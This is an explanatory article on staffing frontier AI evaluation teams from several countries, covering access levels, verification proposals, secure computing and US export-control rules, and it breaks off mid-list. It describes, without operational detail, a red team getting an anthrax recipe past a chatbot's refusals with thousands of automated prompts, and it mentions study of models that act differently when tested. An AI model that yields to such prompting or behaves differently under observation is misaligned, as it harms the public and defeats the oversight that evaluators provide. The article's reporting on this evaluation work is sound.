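# Multinational staffing of teams that evaluate or oversee frontier AI systems

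## What these teams do, and what it means to staff them from several countries

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies, governments and independent organisations employ teams that test these systems and check how developers build and guard them. Most of these teams work for one government or one company, but people worldwide use the systems and bear the risks. This raises the question of whether a team should include nationals of several countries (a mixed team), and what rules on secrecy, vetting and accountability it would need.

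### Evaluation and oversight

Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. One common form is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which four experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused plain requests. The testers then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the safeguard and reports back.

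Other tests measure ability. UK AISI has models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network, a job that usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours. It also studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which would cast doubt on many other results.

A test's results depend a good deal on the testers' choices. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) agree on. The Network links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Its members agree that evaluators should fix the purpose of a test before running it, and decide whether to measure the model's performance in ordinary use or its best possible performance, which takes effort to draw out (elicitation). Evaluators should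 also check transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the result is. Members also agreed that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so some tests have to be multilingual. This is a technical reason to want people of varied backgrounds on a team, but a weak reason to recruit from several nationalities, because a government can often find speakers of a foreign language among its own citizens.

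Oversight covers the developer's practices, records and claims as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which outside experts verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its conduct with the relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a test of the public product would miss the risks from model theft and from models the company uses only internally.

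### Levels of access

How much a team can learn depends on what the developer lets it see. Evaluators with the least access use the public product as any customer would. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public products and information.

The next level is pre-release access, permission to test a model before customers get it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where a tester's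 nationality matters a great deal.

A deeper level of access includes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Evaluators can use the weights to study the model's inner workings, but anyone who copies them has, in effect, taken the product. Brundage and colleagues also include training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. One way to reach such material is through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and people.

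It is not clear how much the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learns about how frontier models are developed. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches to development. These accounts could both be accurate if companies discuss their methods in general terms but hand over no records. The institute has no regulatory power to demand more. Independent evaluators are in a similar position. The big developers can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026.

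Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. They judge the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. A government that suspects a rival's developers of cheating would presumably want that fourth level, but no team can deliver it today, whether its members come from one country or several.

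One way they suggest to protect secrets is for the company to show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In a multinational team, nationality might well decide who is in that group, in which case only members from one country would see the most sensitive material.

### Who employs the evaluators

Developers run internal teams, which have the easiest access to the models and the least independence. Among the independent organisations, METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can carry out on their own, and Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The field was very small until recently. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues could list only six outside evaluators in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale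 Risks from Advanced AI*, including Apollo and the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. They complained of too little diversity among evaluators, but they meant kinds of institution and risk more than nationality.

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times puts the entire workforce at roughly 100, but the institute's own count is the better guide, and it excludes policy and operations staff. Larger published figures, such as the newspaper's £360 million of government backing or the £240 million that Mint gives for 2025, are not annual budgets. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a plan for an additional £120 million in October 2026, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in his Budget,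 according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

CAISI is far smaller. The US government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. AP calls the unit tiny but gives no headcount. It puts the unit's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, while the think tank IFP puts the operational budget at $15 million. In July 2026 the congressman Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for the centre, but FedScoop reported that he withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say what the centre would need. CAISI has lost two directors since April, and AP reports that it has had no permanent leader since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

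The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and draws its staff from across the member states. The Network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a forum whose members keep their own teams. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Britain coordinates it in 2026. China has formed its own institute, according to The New York Times, but does not belong to the Network. The main forum for shared methods therefore lacks the country whose participation would matter most for verification between rivals.

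### Four arrangements that go by the same name

People who call for "international" evaluation may have any of four arrangements in mind.

- A national team hires foreign nationals. Xander Davies, an American, leads UK AISI's red team.
- National teams second staff to one another, so that a person works for one body for a time while still in the employment of another. Britain and Canada promised to explore staff exchanges in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which so far makes this a proposal.
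- Separate national teams run a shared test and pool the results. The British-Canadian statement also proposes coordinated evaluations, and members of the Network have already carried out joint tests.
- An international body employs its own staff. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a consortium of developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate risk evaluations and produce standards.

The last example fits imperfectly because the consortium would delegate much of the testing to other organisations. The EU AI Office is closer in its staffing, though it serves states that already share a legal order.

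These arrangements differ in who employs the evaluator, who receives the findings and who can send the evaluator home. Davies answers to the British government, so his post gives Britain a skilled tester but does not give the US government a vote on the tests or access to the results. A Canadian seconded to London would work at the British institute but keep an employer, a career and perhaps a duty to report at the Canadian one. In joint testing, governments work together but each team stays national, so no foreigner needs to enter another country's secure room. Only in an international body can evaluators owe their main duty to all the member states at once, and even there they will usually return home eventually.

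Some offers fit none of the four. At the end of November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening UK AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). That could mean an all-British team working on behalf of foreign governments. It might help those governments a good deal, but they would have to trust Britain's account of the results.

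### What supporters hope for and opponents fear

The case for mixed staffing rests on three benefits: trust, interoperability and verification. Trust means that people outside the evaluator's country or company believe a finding is competent and honest. Interoperability means that different teams can use each other's tests, tools and results. Verification means giving one party enough evidence to be satisfied that another party, which it does not trust, is keeping a commitment or telling the truth.

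Countries can trust each other and still lack test results they can compare. Britain and Canada are close allies, yet they plan to work on interoperable standards. *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the full text of their statement as printed by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists that work first among three areas for action. A Canadian result is of limited use in London if the British team does not know how hard the Canadians pushed the model. Shared protocols might solve that problem without any exchange of people, but two rivals could run identical tests and still disbelieve each other. The composition of a team seems most likely to matter for trust, because outsiders see only part of the work. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports. A foreign colleague on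 the team could vouch for what the public cannot read, provided that the colleague's own government or public believes the account.

Staffing these teams from several countries also has three drawbacks. The most obvious is the risk of disclosing secrets. Some of these belong to companies, such as model weights and training methods. Testing creates others, because a successful red team can produce instructions for making anthrax or a working attack on a computer network. The Network's members could not agree on what evaluators should share about their methods, even though their governments are on friendly terms.

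The second drawback is divided loyalty, since an evaluator's duties to the team may conflict with duties to their home government. NIST, the parent institute of CAISI, lists among CAISI's duties representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A person on loan from CAISI to an international team would still have that mandate. But such a mandate is also a problem for a single-nation team. An agency whose task is to protect its country's industry has an interest in what it finds, and a team drawn wholly from that agency has no member with a reason to object.

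Staffing a team from several countries can also delay its work. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, published its findings six days after the American developer Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. Vetting a foreign colleague or negotiating who may read a report could easily take longer than that, unless the governments had settled the terms beforehand.

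Three legal concepts can divide a multinational team into members who may see a document and members who may not. A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. A deemed export, in US law, is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's country. Originator control requires anyone who receives information to get the supplier's consent before passing it on. Britain and Canada are better placed than most to work around these restrictions because they plan to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A team with Japanese, Kenyan or French members could not simply use those channels.

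### Why the evidence is indirect

None of the works named so far compares a multinational AI evaluation team with a single-nation one, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published such a comparison. A fair trial would need two equally skilled teams that differed only in nationality and had the same access to the same model at the same time. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that the access was equal, because developers grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Such a trial would also mostly show whether the two teams found the same faults, not whether a sceptical foreign government believed the teams' findings, which is what matters for trust and verification.

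The existing evidence comes from related questions. Theorists have worked out when to believe a biased observer's report. Laws and written agreements set what a foreign colleague may see, and joint tests show whether separate teams reach the same results. The access disputes of 2026 show what governments and companies do when nationality becomes an obstacle. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have employed multinational teams for decades, but they count and sample physical material rather than test software that its owner can change overnight. Exercises and statistical studies of national bias come closest to measuring the effect of nationality itself, but they cover other kinds of work.

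## Theory and proposals: when a mixed team makes a finding more credible

A government can doubt another country's safety report for two reasons. The testers may have missed a fault, or they may have found one and kept quiet because their own government or the developer wanted a clean result. Better methods reduce the chance of a missed fault. Including one of the doubting government's nationals on the team helps mainly with the suspicion of a cover-up, because the government can ask that person what happened. How much this helps depends on how suspicious the government was at the start and how much its national could see.

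### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe, and a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true. An honest team reports "safe" 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A captured team, whose home government or client dictates its findings, always reports "safe". These figures are hypothetical.

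If the foreign government sees a 40% chance of capture, it expects a "safe" report with probability 0.94 when the claim is true (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) and 0.46 when the claim is false (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4). By Bayes' rule, a "safe" report then raises its belief that the claim is true to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.46), or about 0.67. If adding one of its own nationals to the team lowers the government's estimate of capture to 5%, the two probabilities become 0.905 and 0.145, and the same report raises its belief to about 0.86. Even if the government were certain that the team was honest, the report would raise its belief only to 0.90, because honest testers make mistakes.

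The table adds a more sceptical government, which starts by giving the claim a 0.2 chance of being true.

| Estimated chance of capture | Belief after a "safe" report, starting from 0.5 | Belief after a "safe" report, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Close allies gain little from a mixed team. If Canada thinks there is a 10% chance that a British team is captured, adding a Canadian member who halves that chance raises its belief in the team's finding from 0.83 to 0.86. The gain is largest between governments that distrust each other, but those governments also have the most to fear from letting in the other side's people.

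Greater confidence in a claim is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose that having one of its nationals on the team raises a government's confidence in the other side's claim from 67% to 86%. A government that would hold back its own developers once it was 80% sure would then change its policy. A government with a threshold of 60% or 95% would make the same decision with or without its national on the team.

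A foreign government does not need one of its own nationals on the team to believe a report of "unsafe". In this example only an honest team ever makes such a report, so it lowers the government's belief that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.1, whatever the chance of capture. But foreign members may have motives of their own. If a Chinese evaluator on an American team reports a danger, and the report delays an American product, officials in Washington may suspect that the delay was the aim. A mixed team could therefore make alarming findings less credible at home, even if it makes reassuring ones more credible abroad.

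If pressure on the home team stays as likely as before, the new member has to prevent seven out of eight false reports to cut the chance of capture from 40% to 5%. That takes technical skill, access to the raw transcripts and a way to raise disagreements with their own government. A member who can prevent only half of the false reports leaves the chance of capture at 20% and the belief at 0.77. One who sees only the final summary prevents none, but the report still carries their name. A government that took the name as proof that the chance had fallen to 5% would hold a belief of 0.86 when only 0.67 was justified.

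A member also reassures only the governments that trust that member. A Canadian on an American team may reassure Canada but do little to reassure China, which may well see Canadians and Americans as being on the same side. Some governments would distrust even their own citizen after a few years abroad. If five states doubt a finding, they must either agree on one person they all trust or each send someone.

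The example assumes that adding a foreign member does not change the team's skill, but security rules could keep foreign members out of some of the work, which might make the results less accurate. If accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, a "safe" report from a team with a 5% chance of capture would raise the belief that the system is safe only to 0.73. At about 69% accuracy, the benefit of adding the foreign member would disappear. Even 90% may be too high for current methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. If that is right, even an honest mixed team could not settle the question with such tests.

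### The cost in leaks

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of ten members has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. Adding three members who each have a 3% yearly chance raises it to 1 − (0.995^10 × 0.97^3), or about 13.2%. Over five years, the chance would be about 22% for the team of ten and 51% for the team of thirteen.

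Most of the rise comes from the 3% assumed for each extra member. Three extra members at 0.5% would bring the yearly figure only to 6.3%, while one at 3% would bring it to 7.7%. On these numbers, a government that wants to reassure a single rival would do better to admit one well-placed colleague than a delegation.

The calculation treats leaks as independent, but often they would not be. Three people on loan from the same ministry answer to the same superiors, and an intelligence service that wanted the secret might approach all three or only the one best placed to get it. If the three always acted together, they would add no more risk than one person. A shared weakness, such as a badly guarded document system, raises the risk because it can expose all the team's secrets at once.

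It also assumes the rates are known. Nobody can measure them well, because successful spies do not show up in the statistics, and nationality is a crude guide to who will spy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. A rule admitting only US citizens would have excluded Fuchs, but not the Americans Belfield also names as Soviet spies, among them the Rosenbergs and the Greenglasses.

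The risk the newcomers add also depends on how well everyone else guards the same secret. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If thieves already had a 30% yearly chance of stealing the secret from the developer, the three foreign members would raise the overall risk from about 33% to 39%, a smaller increase than at a well-guarded company. Companies have had two years to improve their security since then, so this argument may be weaker now.

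The 19 points of belief and 8 points of leak risk can't be converted into a common unit. A leaked test score would harm a developer far less than stolen weights would, so the case for admitting a foreign colleague depends heavily on what that colleague can access. A team can set access person by person, but the colleague with the least access is also the least able to prevent a false report.

### Whom the main proposals would send

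Researchers have written a good deal about how states could verify agreements on AI. Most of this work concerns devices and procedures, and it discusses staffing only in passing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of specialised chips over several months. Three rely on hardware: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with a developer's staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The human layers could start soonest because they need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Interviews, for example, fail if enough accomplices can lie undetected.

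The framework has a "Prover", who wants to show compliance, and a "Verifier", who checks it. The Verifier may be a government body or a third party. Baker and colleagues expressly leave aside which organisations should do the checking, so they take no position on mixed teams. Their framework does, however, put a limit on what such a team could achieve. A state has to establish four things:

- The other side produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
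- The evaluation results for those models are correct.
- The other side has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A cheat will exploit whichever of these is easiest to get around. A Chinese tester on an American evaluation team could vouch for the test results of a declared model, but would know nothing about a second model in an undeclared data centre. Mixed staffing therefore reassures a suspicious government less than the worked example suggests, unless other checks cover the remaining three points.

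*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives people a larger role. Its most ready method for tracking chips is to send international inspectors into data centres to count them and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. States could begin this at once if they granted access, whereas most of the technical mechanisms need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If so, the choice of inspectors matters most in the early years of an agreement. The paper's summary does not explain who would appoint the inspectors or whether a state could refuse one.

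Other work leaves the same gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists an international institution's powers, its decision-making and the distribution of power between nations as subjects for future research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, and concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical ones do. Nationality rules are one such problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most ambitious plan, a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. Even this plan makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

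Belfield comes closer to describing an inspectorate. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would write standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow in stages out of the national institutes' evaluations, the Network and the AI summits. Its auditors might eventually enter data centres to run evaluations and tests. To protect trade secrets, Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and suggests that auditors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. He does not say who would choose the auditors, what clearance they would need or how many could come from one country.

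Belfield expects an agency of US allies without China, because of the general antagonism between the US and China, Chinese anger at American chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an allied inspectorate would mostly reassure governments that already trust one another, and those governments have the least to gain, according to the table.

Belfield answers this in discussing a different scheme, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier AI together. He argues that a rival could find such a project less threatening than a purely American one, even if the rival had nobody inside it. The project would have to tell allies and companies when a large training run was due to start, how long it would last and what data it would use, so a single leader could not easily prepare a surprise in secret. The project could also give the rival redacted risk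 assessments and test results. This qualifies the earlier point that a member reassures only those who trust that member, because Beijing could distrust a Dutch engineer and still believe that a secret is harder to keep when the Dutch share it.

The argument holds only to the extent that the allies are independent. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and notify or consult the other participants, and the American security services to run personnel security. He notes that many secure government sites require staff to be citizens, sometimes born in the country, and to have no close friends or family in hostile states. Allies who joined on those terms would still know more than outsiders and could threaten to withdraw, but a rival might reasonably doubt that they would speak up.

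Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which proposes a project without the United States or China. They want mid-sized AI countries to pool computing power, data and researchers, and they calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. They argue that a single state faces few internal obstacles to keeping a technology to itself, while a group of members with differing interests would find it harder to keep refusing all access. The same could apply to test results, since a team that answers to several governments would have more trouble suppressing a bad one.

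But their blueprint is about building AI, and its main text does not cover inspectors, clearances or evaluation staff. It recommends that member states provide oversight while an appointed leadership runs day-to-day work, to avoid slow decisions by consensus. Evaluators could work under the same arrangement, which would at least keep one government from dismissing a tester over an unwelcome finding. The large pool of researchers is also weak evidence of how many could pass a security check in another country.

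The most recent proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), deals with the hardest pair of countries. Published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, it examines how the two governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. Staffing presumably matters most for the oversight approach, in which one side has to believe what people tell it. The paper also considers how the two countries could research verification tools that both would trust. This might be an easier place to start with mixed teams, because engineers can build a measuring device together without access to either country's models.

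### Secure computing environments

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Some of those tools would also let a team test a model without seeing its weights, and let the developer submit the model without seeing the test questions.

The basic device is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test could run in five steps:

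1. The developer and the evaluators agree on a test program, and each side inspects its code.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area, computes a short digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. Each side compares the signed fingerprint with that of the code it approved. A changed program would give a different fingerprint.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluators send in their questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
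5. The program runs the test and releases only what the parties agreed to release, such as a score.

A further check compares the fingerprint of the weights under test with that of the model the developer uses in practice. Otherwise the developer could submit a less dangerous model for testing. Keeping the questions secret serves a similar purpose, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can be certain that the result is genuine without seeing the data. Participants in mock warhead inspections have tried a physical version of this.

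Some people in China would also rather rely on proof than on trust in people. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can show an outsider that an event took place without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also calls for replicable tests by third parties. This gives both sides a shared technical language, but they would still have to agree on whose chips would produce the proof.

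According to the Oxford researchers, confidential computing already works at a limited scale for low-sensitivity calculations on recent Nvidia chips, but extremely sensitive ones will need serious investment in data-centre security. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues add that the Verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. If an American company designed the chip, for example, a Chinese official might ask whether someone had built in a way to forge the signature on which the whole procedure depends.

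For these reasons, Baker and colleagues want companies and national AI institutes to pilot the designs, and skilled attackers to try to break them, before states rely on them. A pilot between friendly institutes would show whether the method works on a large model and how much it slows the tests, but not whether it would withstand a hostile owner. Testing that would require attackers with physical possession of the machine and a government's budget.

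Even a perfect secure environment would replace only part of a mixed team. It suits tests that the parties can write down beforehand and score automatically. Red-teaming is harder to fit in, because testers must read each answer to choose their next question, and the answers can themselves be dangerous, as the anthrax recipe obtained by the British team shows. People would still have to decide how hard to push the model and what score counts as safe. They would also have to do the broader work of oversight, such as conducting interviews and examining company records.

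People from both sides would also have to inspect the program and the hardware. Baker and colleagues foresee network taps that both parties have vetted and small computing clusters that both can physically secure. A mixed group, or two national groups working side by side, could do this work without access to the weights. In the earlier example, the foreign members' 3% chance of leaking the most valuable secret might fall to near the home team's 0.5%, and they could still detect a rigged test. This seems the most promising use of mixed staffing between rivals, provided both governments accept the underlying chips.

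### Calls for an international body in 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call for control of frontier AI. The signatories include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call asks for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation, and that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

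The demand for outside experts is consistent with the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that had already concluded that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. The demand for trusted evaluation in every region is the most relevant to staffing, because a country without its own institute could gain access either by placing someone on another team or through a report it is willing to believe. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the body would begin without the two countries that lead in frontier AI and without the government that runs the best-funded public evaluation team.

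About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower proposal on 13 October. Their open letter, CNA reported, asks for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want developers to keep new frontier models off external networks at first and under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blames the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering.

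A registry would need fewer secrets than a testing team, and its staff could work from reports that companies submit. It might therefore be the easiest international body to staff from many countries, but it would depend on the companies' honesty unless it could send people to check. European leaders are also divided on whether new institutions are needed. Less than three weeks after the Commission signed the September call, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

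France followed with its own text on 9 November. Libnanews (2026) reports that governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent assessments and better incident reporting. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The Élysée's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Britain and Japan, which had stayed out of the September call, took part in the meeting. Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. That position leaves room for secondments and joint tests, but much less for an international inspectorate with its own powers.

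The US administration has chosen voluntary commitments at home and direct talks with China. It did not join the September call, and the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House that month has no formal enforcement mechanism. Lee and Hedlin add in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord does not require companies to report safety problems to regulators, and that no federal law specifically requires them to report incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An American official on an international team might therefore have little to contribute.

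Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue with the United States as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. The two governments have since agreed to open it, and the United States has proposed a way for the two to notify each other of certain incidents. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

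Neither Chinese nor US law currently gives a mixed team a permanent place inside a developer. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give independent outsiders no continuing role in a laboratory while a model is in development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding evaluators with an employee's access, but no US regulation requires this. A Chinese evaluator in San Francisco or an American one in Hangzhou would need the company's consent and both governments' permission.

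## Rules on nationality, clearance and export control

Even if a developer and two governments agreed to place a foreign evaluator inside a laboratory, the evaluator would still need permission to see the test outputs. Employers have nationality rules for hiring, governments decide who may see classified information, and US export law restricts who may receive certain technical knowledge, even within one office. An evaluator with a job on the team and a security clearance can therefore still lack the right to read a chatbot's answers.

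### How reading an answer can count as an export

Under the US deemed-export rule, sharing controlled information with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. In an example from *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), an American in a Manhattan office exports controlled biological information to Canada by sharing prompts that contain it with a Canadian.

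In a test of an AI model, the rule works roughly as follows:

1. An evaluator asks the model how to produce a dangerous pathogen, and the model answers.
2. An export specialist works out whether the answer contains controlled information, such as the technical knowledge needed to produce a listed toxin or weapon.
3. If it does, the specialist checks whether the information is already public in the sense that the regulations require.
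4. If it is not public, the specialist looks at who has read it. A US citizen or permanent resident needs no licence.
5. If a foreign person has read it, the company has made an export and needed a licence or an exemption beforehand.

A chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026). The evaluator reads the model's answer before any legal analysis, which can take an expert hours. A defence contractor knows what a drawing contains before handing it to an engineer, but nobody knows in advance what a model will answer. A test for dangerous knowledge is also most likely to release controlled information when it finds such knowledge. Similarly, an evaluator who gets a model to write a working cyber attack then has the attack on screen.

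A model's answer may not count as public information even if the model learned from public text. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains. Giving an answer to one user also does not make it a publication. A company can still face civil penalties for export violations if a user tricked the model, because those penalties do not depend on intent.

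The Law Reform Institute, an American legal research organisation, tested whether AI models can produce controlled military data. Working with an expert who used to classify military items for the State Department, it asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the results show a legal problem but not how dangerous the answers were. Unreleased models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public ones.

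Much of this legal analysis comes from one small group, as Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute. The responsible agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security published the test results. But at least one developer, OpenAI, also sees a problem, though it would benefit from looser rules. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing and asked for general authorisations to test for weapons risks. The Commerce Department can also restrict access to a model itself, regardless of its outputs, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

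### Commerce Department and State Department rules

Two sets of regulations can apply to the same test. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover technology with civilian and military uses. They restrict, for example, proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen and then how to weaponise it, the first answer might fall under the EAR and the second under ITAR.

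The EAR allow more sharing with foreign colleagues. Certain biological technology needs no licence if it goes to a member of the Australia Group, whose 43 members work together against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Another exception covers foreign ministries, agencies and international organisations that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation. This second exception might help an official on loan from UK AISI, but probably not a British employee of an AI company, because it covers only the foreign government's official use.

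ITAR requires State Department authorisation for almost any transfer of technical data to a foreign person. It has some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these do not cover biological agents. The State Department has a policy of denying authorisation for transfers to Chinese nationals.

The two sets of regulations also treat people who have held more than one nationality differently. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, while under ITAR every citizenship counts, including those the person has given up. A former Chinese citizen who is now British is therefore British under the EAR but both British and Chinese under ITAR.

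Section 126.18 of ITAR is less rigid. Nationality alone does not bar a person from technical data, and the section allows certain transfers if the employee holds a clearance from the host government or the organisation has screened its staff for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. According to Just Security, such screening looks for frequent trips to those countries, lasting links with their citizens or agents, commercial or financial interests there, and any other behaviour that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology ends up with someone the US government has not approved.

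The section is more useful to AI companies as a model than as a permission. It covers people who work for a foreign organisation that the United States has already approved as a recipient. If the State Department had authorised a transfer of unclassified data to UK AISI, the section might allow the institute to show the data to a French employee in London, but it would not allow a company in California to show the same data to a French employee there.

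### Technology control plans and vetting

American companies and universities that handle controlled technology have employed foreign nationals for decades. They do so with a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may reach the technology and under what safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in such a plan. For an AI evaluation team, they might mean the following:

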